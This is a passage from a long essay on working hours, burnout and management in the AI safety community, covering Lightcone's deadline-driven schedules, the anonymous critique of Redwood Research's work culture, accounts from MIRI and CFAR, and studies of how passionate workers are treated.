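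Strict rules do not guarantee leisure. The commenter Jason Green-Lowe estimated that an Orthodox Sabbath leaves about two unscheduled hours after the prayers, meals and songs, and Hoffman accepted the criticism. People can also spend the whole day off recovering from the week. A CFAR staff member who was burning out found some refuge in distinguishing rest from recovery, and wrote about it in *Rest Days vs Recovery Days*. An employee who works 65 hours and then sleeps through Saturday has recovered a little, but has had hardly any of the time that Arnold thought valuable.

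### Guilt and cycles of overwork

People who feel guilty whenever they stop working find it hard to keep slack. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote a series of essays for them called *Replacing Guilt*. He compared such people to a runner who starts a marathon at a sprint and then feels bad about slowing down. He argued that people should judge their work by its results and put in effort only when it improves those results.

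In one of the essays, *Rest in motion*, Soares described how he used to treat work as a finite list, with rest as the reward for finishing it. Each new email or software bug hurt a little because it pushed the reward further away. Since the list never ends, he suggested that people think of work, chores, learning and rest as continuous streams and decide how much time to give each. A family short of money can agree on a food budget once and stop agonising over every item in the shop. Similarly, someone who has decided how much rest they need does not have to justify each evening off.

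Soares thought that most people find inactivity boring, and that the healthy state is to get things done as fast as is sustainable and no faster. A person could accept everything he wrote and settle on 35 hours a week or on 60. Ben, the commenter who happily worked 50 to 70, may already be working at such a pace.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez asked Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, about a pattern she had heard of from therapists who treat people working on existential risks. Fear drives these people to work as hard as they can until they crash, and after a rest they start again. Greenberg called this a bad strategy even for someone who cares only about results. He said that an athlete who wants only an Olympic medal still takes days off, and that nobody wins a race by running at top speed throughout.

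People find the cycle hard to leave because fear and guilt have worked for them before. Greenberg accepted that self-punishment often produces results, but called it "dirty fuel", another podcast guest's term, because of the psychological harm it does. He advised people to try other motives on small, low-stakes tasks and not to give up the old one all at once. When he asked Rodriguez to imagine a dial that controlled how much fear she felt, she said she would turn it much nearer to zero, though not all the way.

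Greenberg suspected that people who neglect their other values feel more drawn to them over time, and that this is one cause of burnout. Rodriguez recognised the conflict. Part of her had wanted to work 80-hour weeks because it seemed the most moral choice, and she said she had to grieve for that wish before she could decide to become a mother.

Near the end of the interview Greenberg gave an equation for the value that a person produces. He named its three factors without spelling out the arithmetic, but he said that work of no importance yields nothing, which means that they multiply:

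value produced = time × efficiency × importance

The value of someone's work can be estimated by multiplying time (the hours put in), efficiency (the output per hour) and importance (how much the output matters by the person's own values). Someone who goes from 40 hours to 50 raises time by 25%, but a 20% fall in efficiency would wipe out the gain. Moving to a project that matters twice as much would double the value without any extra hours. Greenberg thought that extra hours are often the worst way for already productive people to achieve more, a lesson he admitted he keeps having to relearn. He made an exception for people who work too little.

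In the equation, hours are only one of three things a person can change. People disagree about how much efficiency falls as hours rise, and that can't be worked out from the equation or from the comparison with athletes, because a researcher's ability to think may not recover on the same schedule as muscles.

### Alarm that lasts for years

Michael "Valentine" Smith, another co-founder of CFAR, applied a similar argument to the whole community in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He thought that people worried about AI had spent about two decades following much the same strategy of frightening others into giving money or joining the work. He argued that this makes sense in a burning house, but in a house sinking into quicksand over decades, it leaves people facing the same death while also exhausted and scared. He added that people burn out when a problem seems dire and nothing they do visibly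 affects it.

Smith had picked 2028 because he thought many forecasts would have failed by then. A widely read scenario, *AI 2027*, had appeared shortly before. Oliver Habryka replied that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that about 80% of registered predictions would not have failed by 2028. Smith said he hadn't known that, and later conceded that he had been mostly wrong to believe people were making predictions that events could soon disprove.

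The concession removes the reason for choosing 2028 but barely weakens the case for a moderate pace. If the decisive period was seven to twelve years away in 2025, the emergency was long, and by Salamon's first principle people should already have been living fairly normally. One commenter asked why anyone should wait until 2028 to calm down. This person had taken about a decade to get over the despair of learning about existential risk, and had become happier and more productive. Smith said he would have preferred that too, but he had already tried and failed to persuade people to relax at once.

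Smith also speculated in the post that some of the dread comes from pain in infancy, which people project onto the world. He admitted that he was not at all sure of this and that it would be hard to disprove. This part of the post is weaker, but the argument about exhaustion does not depend on it.

### Effort and distorted judgement

In *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026), Elias Schmied gave a reason to ease off that does not depend on burnout. He argued that people in AI safety often can't tell whether their work does good or harm, so they need to watch their own reasoning closely. Trying very hard makes them more likely to rationalise what they are doing and leaves them less slack to question it, so he concluded that, other things being equal, they should try less hard.

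The possible harms on his list include regulation that makes matters worse, activism that turns people against the cause, and safety research that speeds up AI development. He noted that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He was sceptical of several of the worries but thought nobody could ignore them all. He also quoted Holden Karnofsky, who thinks his own work may have less than a 51% chance of doing more good than harm.

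Reflection is worth more relative to extra hours when a project is almost as likely to do harm as good. Suppose, for simplicity, that the good and bad outcomes are equally large. At odds of 51 to 49, the project's expected value is only 2% of what it would be if success were certain. A little reflection that improves the odds to 52 to 48 doubles that value, as would working 80 hours a week instead of 40. But if the odds start at 70 to 30, the same one-point improvement adds only 5%. Schmied's argument is therefore very strong for people who can barely tell whether their work helps or harms, but modest for people with good reason to think it helps.

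The claim that effort distorts judgement needs more support than he gave it. He wrote that the harder people push towards a goal, the more they bend the evidence to justify it. In a footnote he added only that this is well known in psychology and that the AI model Opus 4.8 wrote the sentence. He also suggested that wanting something and believing it are hard to tell apart even in the brain, but a commenter replied that the difference could hardly be more stark. It is also unclear how much this has to do with working hours, since a person can be obsessed with a plan while working 35 hours a week or fairly detached from it while working 60.

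A reader on the EA Forum commented that careful reflection can be a way of trying hard, and that the real danger is racing towards a fixed goal. Schmied replied that he was unhappy with his own framing. He had already said that he did not know how hard people in the field were working, and that the arguments for trying harder might outweigh those against it.

### Whether rest repays the time

Ben's defender raised the best objection to a moderate pace, which is that rest has to help more than the work it displaces. Soares and Greenberg make a good case against exhaustion, but they do not really answer this objection, because someone can avoid exhaustion and still wonder whether to work another five hours.

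A researcher who cuts their week from 60 hours to 45 has to make each remaining hour worth a third more to achieve as much. Feeling fresher may not be enough, but moving to a better project easily could be, and Salamon, Arnold and Schmied all think that people with slack are more likely to see that they should move. Their arguments answer the objection on its own terms, because they concern the importance of the work more than its speed.

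But it may not take fifteen hours a week to get this benefit. Someone who works ten hours a day for six days and keeps a strict Sabbath works 60 hours a week and still gets Hoffman's regular chance to step back. The argument from slack therefore supports protected time more clearly than it supports a 40-hour week. Arnold might reply that useful thoughts come at odd moments during the working week, such as in the shower, and only when the person isn't already preoccupied with urgent tasks. He may be right, but this is hard to show, because nobody can count the ideas that people missed by working long hours.

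Giving up hours of output to think is most worthwhile for people who choose what others work on. A research lead with a team of six, each working 40 hours, directs 240 hours of work a week. If the lead gives up five hours of their own output to think about whether the team is working on the right question, the team's work has to improve by only about 2% to make up for the lost time. An administrator with a fixed list of visa applications to file has much less to gain.

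## Hours that rise and fall with deadlines

Work on a conference can't be put off until next week, as visa applications often can, because the guests arrive on Friday whether or not their rooms are ready. People who run events or build things for other people's launches often think hours should depend on the deadline and on what each person can stand, rather than being fixed.

Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley non-profit, is the best-documented example in AI safety of hours that vary with deadlines. It runs the LessWrong forum and Lighthaven, a campus that hosts conferences, fellowships and visiting researchers. Its staff write about their work unusually often, and almost everything public about its hours comes from their posts and the organisation's job advertisements. No outsider seems to have checked these accounts.

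### One room, one priority

In September 2022 Jacob Lagerros, who led one of Lightcone's teams, published *How my team at Lightcone sometimes gets stuff done*, which gives the rules his team had followed in its most productive periods. Nearly all the rules are meant to keep people from having to wait for each other. Lagerros warned readers that he was an early founder who had not yet seen the long-term results.

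Each team has one lead, who makes every decision they have not delegated, because reaching consensus is slow. On Monday the lead sets the top priority. Everyone then keeps a block of time free of scheduled meetings, so that anyone who can help with the priority is available. Teams hold meetings with outsiders on a single day of the week.

Nobody works remotely, and each team shares a room, since the fastest way to get an answer is to walk over and ask. Staff reply to direct messages almost immediately, and they are allowed to interrupt most meetings with a question that takes a minute to answer. Lagerros gave the example of booking a flight when one colleague has the password, another has the card details and a third has to approve using the card. If everyone takes a day to reply, the booking can take a week.

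Staff often work in pairs, even on tasks they could divide. Two people catch each other's mistakes and keep each other focused, and the work can go on if one is away. Lagerros accepted that splitting up might get more tasks done at once, but he cared more about how soon the top priority was finished. His colleague Raymond Arnold later wrote that pairing mattered even more than the post suggested. He thought people who work alone for long may feel more productive at first, then slide into avoiding things without noticing.

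Lagerros also wanted everyone to be full-time. He thought a person who works 40 hours is much more than twice as valuable as one who works 20, because part-timers lose track of what is going on and leave others waiting. He expected the same to hold for even longer weeks, until people became overworked and their value fell sharply. But in the experience of a commenter from drug discovery, part-timers among experienced scientists who served several projects did at least as well per hour, partly because they had an excuse to skip useless meetings and kept thinking about the work on their days off.

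### Interruptions and research

The commenters mainly doubted whether anyone could concentrate in such an office. One had worked at several fast-growing companies and hated the constant interruptions, but conceded that everything moved much faster. This person typically spent 40 hours a week being interrupted, then another 20 to 30 clearing the backlog and doing work that needed concentration, as did almost all of their colleagues. The lead of Lightcone's LessWrong team similarly reported doing concentrated work outside regular hours to be available during them.

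Some of the long hours therefore result from the method. A 65-hour week of this kind may include at most 25 hours of concentrated work, the amount "JoshYou" reported getting from a week of about 45 hours.

Lagerros admitted that his rules interfered with deep work, and said he wasn't sure how to balance the two. But he thought that working alone for long periods can hide mistakes, and quoted an example from the business book *The Lean Startup*. A designer who finishes thirty drawings before showing anyone learns about the problems only when the engineers start asking questions, which then interrupt the next thirty drawings. Researchers can make the same mistake by spending three months on an experiment when a colleague would have spotted the flaw in the first week. However, a hard proof may not divide into parts small enough to show someone every afternoon. Another staff member said that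 Lightcone would probably organise itself differently if it did more engineering or mathematics.

One reader thought Lightcone ran on a "very chaotic/heroic model" and hoped that a steadier institution would write a similar document. Lagerros agreed that the hours were sometimes heroic, but said he did not fully understand why they were connected to the way the team worked. He saw no obvious reason why a team working closer to 40 hours a week than 80 couldn't follow the same rules. His best explanation was that people whom others depend on have to be reachable at odd times. Even so, the team almost never woke anyone up, and tried hard not to contact people who had said they were resting. A colleague said that the team sometimes dropped things because it had taken on too much. This problem has more to do with how many projects a team accepts than with whether it works in one room.

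### An average of 50 hours, and the occasional all-nighter

When Lightcone advertised for someone to manage Lighthaven, it said the job would average 50 hours a week, with many quieter weeks and quite a few much longer ones. The manager would regularly work evenings and weekends, when most events happen, and could take weekdays off afterwards. Lightcone also offered a bed on site during events and other intense periods, which saves a tired person the journey home but also makes it easier to keep working late.

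Jobs that average 50 hours a week can be very different. If one week in four takes 75 hours, the other three have to average less than 42, so how good the offer is depends on whether those weeks are actually quiet. Candidates could find this out for themselves, because Lightcone planned a two-week work trial (a paid period of real work before the employer decides whether to hire), then another of three months, which would probably include several events.

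A more recent advertisement, for Lightcone's core team of seven generalists, describes a more intense job, with many of the staff routinely working 60 hours a week. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation, wrote that about one all-nighter every six months was a sign of a well-calibrated workload. The team averaged slightly fewer, which suggested to him that it should take on a little more ambitious commitments.

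There is some logic to this, because a team that always finishes comfortably may be turning down projects it could have managed. But all-nighters may also result from poor planning or a client's late changes, so their number is not a very good measure of ambition. It also doesn't reflect any damage the lost sleep does to the work. The software developer Armin Ronacher, who has enjoyed many all-nighters, says an unproductive morning always follows. He thinks they should be a completely personal choice and never the basis of a company's culture. Candidates who read about all-nighters in a job advertisement can decide not to apply, but people who already work there may find it hard to go home at midnight while their colleagues stay.

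In October 2025 Lightcone built the website for a report on American politics within a week, and pulled about three all-nighters to do it. Habryka estimated that this raised the whole project's impact by 60 to 70%. He thought the short notice made Lightcone's contribution more valuable, since he knew of nobody else who could have done the job so suddenly. He did not say how many people shared the three nights, but for one person they would have been eighteen months' worth at his preferred rate of one every six months. An organisation valued for taking on urgent work at short notice will also keep getting requests for it.

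### Why the peaks might pay

In a memo to his staff, *Increasing returns to marginal effort are common*, Habryka (2025) argued that for much of Lightcone's work, the tenth hour of a day is worth more than the third. Most arguments for moderate hours assume the opposite. In a winner-take-all competition, all the effort is wasted unless the last bit is enough to win. He also thought that longer hours reduce the need for coordination, because a project then needs fewer people.

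In a company of 80 people, spending 30 minutes a week keeping up with each colleague would fill each person's 40-hour week. In Habryka's model of a business with 400 employees, the first 30 hours of an employee's week produce about $300 of value, the next ten about $700 and the next twenty about $1,667.

The effect is much smaller in a small team. In a group of seven, coordinating with each of six colleagues for 30 minutes a week takes three hours. That leaves 37 hours out of 40, or 57 out of 60, so working 50% more hours gives 54% more productive time. In the model, an hour late on Saturday also counts the same as one on Monday morning, which is the point in dispute. Coordination is therefore a weak reason for Lightcone's core team to work 60 hours, though the argument about winning may still apply to some of its projects.

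Habryka listed cases where extra effort has diminishing returns, and told staff that they would often want to do only half a job on a project. He described such times as good for relaxing, exploring and saving energy for when effort achieves more. He also warned staff that, as their boss, he had many reasons to conclude that they should give everything to the company. If intense work made someone worse at judging whether Lightcone was the right place for them, he wanted them to work a little less. He supported staff spending two or three weeks a year on work trials at other organisations.

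### Deadlines that pull work out of people

Ben Pace of Lightcone, who defended his 50- to 70-hour weeks in the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, added that he couldn't choose his hours because they depended on what the work required. As far as he could recall, deciding to work harder had never succeeded. He could do more only by choosing projects in which other people set the deadlines, such as events with guests coming or software whose users wanted something fixed.

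If Pace is typical, it is fairly useless to tell staff to work more hours, or to tell them to slow down while they are still responsible for next week's conference. The decision that matters is whether to hold the conference at all, and someone makes it months earlier.

Another commenter could work only in short, intense, unpredictable bursts and had to rest for a while after each one. This person did their best work during the bursts. Pace thought this probably applied more to people whose work depends on inspiration, or who have personal difficulties that make bursts exhausting. He did not think his own long weeks did him much harm.

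Working in bursts may be a habit that some people can change. Another LessWrong commenter used to write that way, but switched to a steady pace after reading about studies that favoured it. A 6,000-word essay then took between 12 and 18 hours instead of about 40, and the commenter thought the essays were better too. This is only one person's recollection. The commenter also suspected that bursts still suit work that needs a critical mass of effort at one moment, such as an auction. The same is probably true of a conference, while a research paper is probably more like an essay.

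### Saving effort for the last year

The commenter who worked in bursts would push past those limits if the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world, were a year away, but doing so now seemed a bad idea. A comment in the same thread generalised this into advice to relax more today and sprint harder as the end gets near, except for people who think it is less than two years away. It also suggested that some people should always be sprinting in case the end comes early.

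This is appealing because it takes short timelines seriously without requiring anyone to live in a permanent emergency, but it is hard to know when the last year has begun. One of the people who wrote *AI 2027* said in the thread that his estimate had moved about a year later over the previous twelve months, which left the end about as far away as before. Habryka expected things to become "continuously more crunch-like", in which case there may be no obvious day to start.

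It is safer to start a period of long hours late than early. Suppose someone normally works 45 hours a week, and can work 70 for a year but then needs a year at 30 to recover. If they start a year too early, they will work 30 hours a week in the year that matters most. If they start six months late, they will average 57.5 hours that year, and even if they don't start until it is over, they will have worked 45.

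But saving effort for the end only makes sense if it will still be useful then. An engineer can run more safety tests in the final months, whereas a new research field or a law may take years to have any effect. People doing that slower work have much less reason to save their effort for later.

### Breathing hard on a hike

Another problem for managers who let hours vary from person to person is that staff copy them. The head of events at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, described this on the EA Forum. She worked a lot and seemed to be working all the time, partly because she had two toddlers and worked early mornings, evenings and weekends to make up for interruptions. Her team found it hard to believe her when she told them to take time off.

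She compared the team to a group on a challenging hike. When hiking, she sometimes holds her breath because she worries that others will hear her breathing hard, and then has to stop much sooner. She wanted her staff to feel free to breathe as loudly as they needed and to stop for rests. She thought people should work whatever hours let them sustainably do their best work, whether that was 60 a week or 40. She also wanted them to have the energy to work especially hard before events.

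One reader liked the post but pointed out that the choice was between 100% and 150% of a full-time week, and that some people, including this reader, struggle to manage 100%. Examples like the manager's can make 60 hours look like what ambitious people do and 40 like the minimum, even if nobody intends it. The manager agreed that the idea also applied below 40 hours, and said she had first used the analogy to reassure a struggling colleague about working less than that.

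Another manager asked how to pay two people fairly when one works 60 hours and the other 40. She replied that salaries at her organisation don't generally depend on hours, but that someone who can sustain long, productive weeks will probably perform better and may be promoted sooner. Staff can notice this without anyone setting a 60-hour rule, and some will try to copy a pace that doesn't suit them. She had also seen people cut their hours, make better decisions as a result and get promoted for it. The reassurance would be easier to believe if managers talked about those promotions.

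### When the next deadline is already there

Hours that rise with deadlines also have to fall afterwards. *Sustained effort potential and obligation* describes an imaginary runner who can manage 5 kilometres every day and decides to try 7. By the third day the runner is exhausted and goes back to the usual 5, but gives up at the fourth kilometre. Similarly, a team that has just finished a hard sprint can't count on its normal capacity the next week. A LessWrong commenter described how people who get too tired to cook or keep up a bedtime routine eat and sleep worse, which leaves them with even less energy to recover.

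In November 2025, 41 writers came to Lighthaven for Inkhaven, a month-long residency that required them to publish a blog post every day. Pace was its main organiser, according to Gwern, an essayist whom Lightcone invited to take part. During the programme Pace wrote *Reasons why I cannot sleep*, saying his therapist had never seen him so tired. A reader replied that, from the inside, Inkhaven ran as smoothly as a project in its tenth year.

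The replies suggest that work was not his only trouble, so long hours may not fully explain his tiredness. His case still shows that an event can look effortless to the guests while its organiser is worn out. In *A statistical analysis of Inkhaven*, Pace wrote that coaching residents while running so much of the programme had been a mistake, because he had spent too little time with them. One resident thought the daily pace was excellent but still wanted a day off each week to rest and plan.

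Hiring more people doesn't necessarily create quiet weeks. The events manager who used the hiking analogy had roughly quadrupled her team in a year, but the team had also expanded its conferences and added retreats and community events. When a reader suggested lowering expectations or building in spare capacity, she said she could decide to be less ambitious but didn't want to. Her work piled up whenever she was away, so taking a holiday she didn't feel she needed left her more stressed.

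An organisation can also give up a commitment altogether. According to a message quoted in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, Lightcone closed its shared offices for people in AI safety partly because running them kept taking time and effort and causing stress and distraction. Before the closure, a staff member interviewed the leaders of three organisations that had their main office there, along with 13 other people. The closure gave Lightcone's staff some relief, but the three organisations had to find somewhere else to work.

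## The case that management matters more than hours

Lightcone's leaders could close an office when running it exhausted them, but most employees can't make that kind of decision. If their employer has picked the wrong project or hired faster than it can train people, they can work harder, put up with it or leave. Some people in AI safety therefore think that bad management harms committed staff more than long weeks do. They might accept 60 hours a week in a job with clear expectations and a helpful manager, but object to 45 in a job where one bad month can get someone fired.

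The evidence from AI safety consists of accusations, replies to them and personal recollections. Research on how workers' devotion affects the way they are treated comes from other occupations.

### The critique of Redwood Research

In March 2023 an anonymous account called Omega posted a long critique of Redwood Research on the EA Forum, the first in a series called *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. Redwood is a Berkeley non-profit that began technical safety research in 2021. It had received about $14 million for its own operations and ran the shared office at Constellation. The critics included a senior safety researcher and a junior one. Their section on work culture drew on confidential conversations with current and former staff and with people who spent time in the building.

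Redwood had grown quickly to a peak of 15 researchers, including people on trial, but had ten when the critique appeared. About ten people had left, some in rounds of layoffs. The most serious allegation was that Redwood had fired several people, sometimes with little warning, after a personal problem or a conflict at work had made them temporarily less productive. The critics also thought burnout was alarmingly common, and that unpaid leave was one of the better options for some employees. They gave Redwood some credit for offering leave, but doubted it did so consistently.

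They knew of at least four people who had left, considered leaving or turned down work there because of the culture and the lack of diversity, mainly the shortage of women. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts people who considered leaving but stayed together with those who resigned, and it doesn't show how many objected to overwork.

Redwood's work trials could last for months, and the longest the critics had heard of lasted four. Several people had found the pressure and uncertainty stressful. People on trial are always being assessed, so they have a strong reason to work late. The critics accepted that trials are one of the more reliable ways to find out whether a person and a job suit each other, but wanted Redwood to set a standard length, state its expectations clearly, review people formally and make offers sooner. Lightcone's two trials for its campus manager would also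 take almost four months in total, but Lightcone gave the length in its advertisement, so candidates could decide in advance whether the job was worth the risk.

The critics said Redwood gave its staff too little support and training, which they thought made the organisation less productive over time. They said they did not oppose long hours or an intense culture in general, since some situations call for them and some people can sustain them.

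They also pointed out that an employer does not bear all the harm when someone burns out. If a researcher leaves the field after a year, every organisation that might have employed them later loses a potential hire, while their first employer can hire the next applicant. An employer might therefore benefit from wearing people out even when the field as a whole does not. This argument holds whether or not the allegations about Redwood are true, and it applies to any organisation with plenty of applicants.

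### How far the evidence goes

The critics stayed anonymous because they thought giving their names would be professionally unwise. They also left out details that might have identified their sources, which makes the allegations about firings almost impossible to check. *Against anonymous hit pieces*, a response to the series, accepted that anonymity can help whistleblowers, but argued that people have a right to face their accusers and that anonymous attacks on an organisation's competence or character are clearly open to abuse.

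Redwood saw a draft before publication and sent corrections, which the critics acknowledged. Omega told a commenter that the critics had spent at least 50 hours on the post. In later reflections, the main writer, who had no background in technical safety research, admitted that Omega had not examined some contributions as carefully as it should have. The critics also removed a complaint about unwelcome flirting because the incident had not happened at Constellation.

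Some comments supported the critics. One person who said they had worked at Redwood described the experience as awful, mainly because of the kind of treatment the critics had reported. The forum's moderators noted that anyone can create an anonymous account, a warning they also added to other anonymous posts. Another commenter had learned from an automated email that Redwood had ended their short contract early, then wrote to several staff and got no answer. This person thought it very uncharacteristic of Redwood and, after talking to Buck Shlegeris, attributed it to a communication problem.

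A woman from ARC Evals (later METR), who was socially very close to Redwood, gave a more balanced view. She praised Redwood's training programme and its shared office, where she felt comfortable and had never felt she needed to defer to anyone. But she also said Redwood's culture and management style had not been great in various ways, which she blamed partly on the normal difficulties of a new organisation and partly on unforced errors.

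She suggested that managers get coaching and give each employee concrete praise at least once a week. When they let someone go, she wanted them to explain that hiring is uncertain and that people who do badly at one organisation may do well at another. Redwood seemed to her to believe this already but not to say it clearly enough. Hearing it could affect whether a young researcher who has just moved to Berkeley for their first job in the field looks for another safety job or gives up.

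### What Redwood has said

Redwood privately disagreed with the critics' claim that its leaders did not feel work culture was pressing. The critics had also written that some of the leaders did not consider burnout among several employees a significant issue. That is at least plausible, since Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, had publicly argued the year before that the best amount of burnout might be quite high. But his argument was general and does not show how he treated his staff.

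Nate Thomas, the chief executive, replied in the comments that he shared many of the concerns. He thought Redwood's most important mistake was growing too quickly, which put stress on inexperienced managers. Two people at Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, had warned him about this several times. He felt bad that the rapid growth had contributed to some people having an unexpectedly bad time at Redwood, and he expected a smaller staff to get better management and more chances to develop. The parts of the critique he disputed concerned research.

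Thomas did not address the alleged firings in his comment. A reader then asked him whether Redwood had ever let someone go because a personal event had made them less productive, and whether it had a leave policy and a clear process with warnings. The critics had heard that Redwood was changing who managed its researchers and planned to give two months' notice or feedback instead of letting people go abruptly.

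The replies make it fairly clear that Redwood was badly managed in its first two years, because its chief executive and a sympathetic outsider both acknowledged serious mistakes. The claim that it fired people for having a bad patch has much weaker support, and nobody has published the details that would settle it.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), gave a much fuller account of how the organisation grew and shrank. Ryan Greenblatt joined in late 2021 and later helped to lead it. In mid-2021 Redwood had six or seven staff and planned to double its technical team every six months, a strategy Shlegeris later called foolish. A year later it had about 20 people, many of them interns or part-timers. As its leaders lost faith in their first research projects, staff left, partly because they wanted to and partly because Shlegeris wanted them to. He sometimes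 told people how they could try to make the job work, but warned that it would probably be difficult and that he was not very optimistic.

Redwood had four full-time staff by the time it wrote its first paper on AI control, a set of methods for staying safe even if an AI system is working against its users. Its leaders were thinking of closing it and joining AI companies. Greenblatt recalled that when employees asked how secure their jobs were, the answer was "Not at all. Who knows?" The organisation later shrank to its two leaders, then grew to 12 full-time employees, and at the time of the podcast planned to expand further.

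In this account, people left because projects failed or jobs did not suit them, and it barely mentions workload. That fits the view that management was the main problem, though the account comes from the managers themselves. Shlegeris concluded that an organisation should work out what it wants to do before hiring many people. He also thought a larger staff would have worked much better with either of two experienced researchers whom Redwood had nearly recruited. Greenblatt was less sure about one of them, who did not know in 2022 what he knows now.

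### Whether fewer hours would have helped

The critique gives no figures for how long people worked at Redwood, so nobody can answer Dan Hendrycks's question about how much of the discontent was about hours. It is a pity that the critics didn't ask the people they interviewed, because the answer would bear directly on what Redwood should have changed.

Another commenter, who had talked to people who worked at Redwood or had considered working there, thought the critics had found real problems but had not shown what to do about them. The commenter did not think it was obvious that the natural remedy of shorter hours, such as ten fewer a week for everyone, would lead Redwood to produce more in the long run.

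Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, described a case where better decisions would have saved time. Redwood's first large project tried to train a language model never to produce a certain kind of harmful text. The team stopped its follow-up work after several months of disappointing progress, and Steinhardt thought it should have been able to make that decision after one or two. It had lost a few weeks to a problem that earlier researchers had described.

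Suppose the follow-up work took five months and two would have been enough. Stopping on time would have freed three months for something better. Working 60 hours a week instead of 40 for all five months would have added the equivalent of two and a half months, all spent on a failing approach. Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should not have done its next main line of research at all. If he is right, Redwood lost even more time to working in the wrong direction.

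Hours still matter. A badly chosen project is more exhausting at 60 hours a week than at 40, and managers working 60 hours may be slower to notice the mistake. A small organisation can also change its hours immediately, while its managers may need years to get better at choosing projects.

### MIRI and CFAR

Jessica Taylor described a different kind of harm in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and had taken part in CFAR events. She had said little in public until then, largely because she was afraid. She changed her mind after readers responded well to Zoe Curzi's account of her time at Leverage Research, an unrelated organisation in the Bay Area.

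Taylor's complaints were mainly about secrecy and fear, not hours. She wrote that MIRI had told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, in case the answer revealed a secret project. She connected the secrecy and the constant talk of an approaching catastrophe with a severe mental health crisis she had soon after leaving.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered. But he said his own memories more or less matched those of another commenter, a colleague who had been at MIRI for almost exactly the same period. This colleague agreed that MIRI had become more secretive, but did not remember anyone ever forbidding staff to know broadly what others were doing.

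Other readers disputed the comparisons. One thought it was damaging to mention Leverage without saying clearly that what happened there was substantially worse. Another said MIRI and CFAR had such different expectations of staff and rules about confidentiality that it made little sense to describe them together. A widely read comment put much of the blame on a circle of friends who were hostile to both organisations. One of the people it discussed replied to correct a false statement about themselves, so the comment's account needs as much caution as Taylor's.

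In the same discussion, an anonymous commenter alleged that ordinary employees at CFAR found it hard to keep their thoughts and feelings private, because they were expected to join group exercises that examined them, such as circling, in which people sit together and talk about how they feel at that moment. Another former member of staff thought this sounded true, but disagreed about the purpose of circling and was puzzled by the distinction between ordinary staff and leaders. They had boycotted the sessions for several months until CFAR told them that attending was part of the job.

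Anna Salamon, CFAR's co-founder, was relieved that Taylor had raised the subject. She admitted she was afraid to describe what had gone wrong, because it might make good people look bad, and many of them had made sacrifices at her request.

Readers can reasonably accept that MIRI kept some work secret and that at least one CFAR employee had to attend sessions they disliked. The cause of Taylor's illness is still disputed, and no comment thread could establish it. But a 40-hour week would not have resolved any of these complaints. An employer that requires staff to be emotionally open can harm them even if they work normal hours.

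### Zookeepers and passionate workers

People who ask a lot of devoted staff usually mean well, and the staff often agree. Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson studied this in *The Call of the Wild* (2009), a paper about zookeepers, many of whom love their dirty, poorly paid work. They interviewed 23 keepers, then tested the resulting ideas in a survey of 982 keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada.

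Zookeepers who felt called to their work found more meaning in it and identified with it more strongly. They were also more likely to see it as a moral duty, and more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it. But they also held their zoo to a higher standard and expected its managers to care about the animals as much as they did. A survey at one point in time cannot show that a sense of calling causes any of this, but the findings suggest why former employees of a mission-driven organisation may be unusually hurt when its managers let them down.

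Jae Yun Kim and three colleagues ran eight studies with more than 2,400 participants for *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation* (2020). In most of the studies, participants read about a worker who was treated poorly and judged how legitimate the treatment was. Examples included unpaid extra hours, weekend work that took the person away from their family, and demeaning tasks outside their job. Participants found the treatment more legitimate when they believed the worker was passionate about the job.

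Participants assumed that a passionate worker would have volunteered anyway and that the work was its own reward, which helped to explain the difference. The effect also worked in reverse. When participants read about a graduate student whose supervisor was abusive and set unreasonable deadlines, they took the student to be more passionate than one whose supervisor behaved well.

These judgements were about imaginary workers, so they don't show how often managers exploit real ones. But both beliefs could easily arise in AI safety. A manager may ask a researcher to work on Saturday because the researcher would probably have come in anyway. A visitor who sees full desks at ten in the evening may conclude that everyone there loves the work. Some do, but others may be staying because their colleagues are.

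The comparison with zookeepers does not hold for pay. The critics estimate that a junior or mid-level research engineer at Redwood earned $150,000 to $250,000 a year, compared with $200,000 to $500,000 for similar work at a company. These engineers give up a good deal of pay for the mission, but they are not poor and can usually find another job. Assistants, event staff and fellows have less to fall back on.

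### When work, home and friends overlap

Before the Redwood critique appeared, Julia Wise, who supported community members at the Centre for Effective Altruism, posted advice she had given to a friend starting a job at a fast-moving, ambitious organisation focused on existential risk, where staff had short timelines. She had told the friend that the organisation "is not trying to guard you against burnout" and that they would have to decide how much protection they needed. Wise did not name the organisation, and thought the advice would apply to any that fitted the description. The critics later wrote that much of it applied to Redwood.

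A commenter doubted that an employer could be right to make no effort to prevent something as common and devastating as burnout. Wise replied that such organisations surely did something, but that managers with limited time would often put other priorities ahead of preventing burnout. She did not think the choice between 40 and 60 hours a week was obvious, since people in corporate law and medicine work long hours for years, though in medicine the quality of care can suffer.

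Her warning is useful to people who already know their limits, but many new recruits don't, and may find out only by going past them. Managers have seen more people burn out, so they are better able to spot the signs. It seems wrong to leave all of the responsibility with recruits.

The commenter who questioned the ten-hour cut was bothered that some people felt misled or unable to say what they needed, but did not object to people joining a culture that expected a certain number of hours and level of intensity. On this view, people can consent to overwork only if they know what they are agreeing to and can speak up when it stops working.

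Recruiters sometimes find it hard to be that frank. Greenblatt said in the Redwood podcast that tech chief executives often pitch jobs with far more confidence than the facts justify, while an honest pitch from Redwood might have to admit that the job could turn out badly. He and Shlegeris wondered whether they were pitching too timidly. A cautious pitch may lose them some good candidates, but the people who join will have a fair idea of the risk.

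It is also harder to leave a job when the rest of one's life depends on it. For many people in the field, work, housing, dating and friendship are closely linked. In her other piece of advice to her friend, Wise suggested that anyone who had been through bitter break-ups or fallen out with housemates or colleagues should keep these parts of life more separate. She added that two people who have little to do with each other today might be in the same chain of management within a year.

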